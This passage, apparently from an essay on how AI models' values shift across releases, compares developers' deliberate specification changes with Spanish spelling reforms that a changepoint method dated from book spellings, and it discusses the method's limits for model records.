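Developers also change their models' values on purpose. OpenAI writes its Model Spec for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. Drift and attraction both describe what happens under a given set of forces. A developer who rewrites the specification, replaces the judge or discards the old data changes those forces, and neither theory predicts when that will happen or in which direction.

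Spelling reform is a useful comparison because an authority changes the rules on a known date. Guerrero Montero and colleagues studied five changes that Spain's Royal Academy made between 1763 and 1881. They let the strength of selection change at an unknown time and estimated the most likely date from the spellings in books. In all five cases, the estimated date was within 12 years of the reform. For example, the odds of finding the old spelling "ss" were falling by about 1% every five years before the Academy replaced it with "s" in 1763, and by about 31% every five years afterward.

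Researchers could use the same method to look for breaks in a record of models, but six releases are too few for it to work well. A dated list of changes to the specification, judges and training data would help much more, because researchers could then compare releases made while the training stayed the same.

Even a change with a known date may not have caused what followed it. When the Royal Spanish Academy replaced "x" with "j" in many words in 1815, writers were already abandoning the old spelling, and selection against it was stronger before the detected break than after. Developers may likewise add a rule to a specification because their models already follow it.
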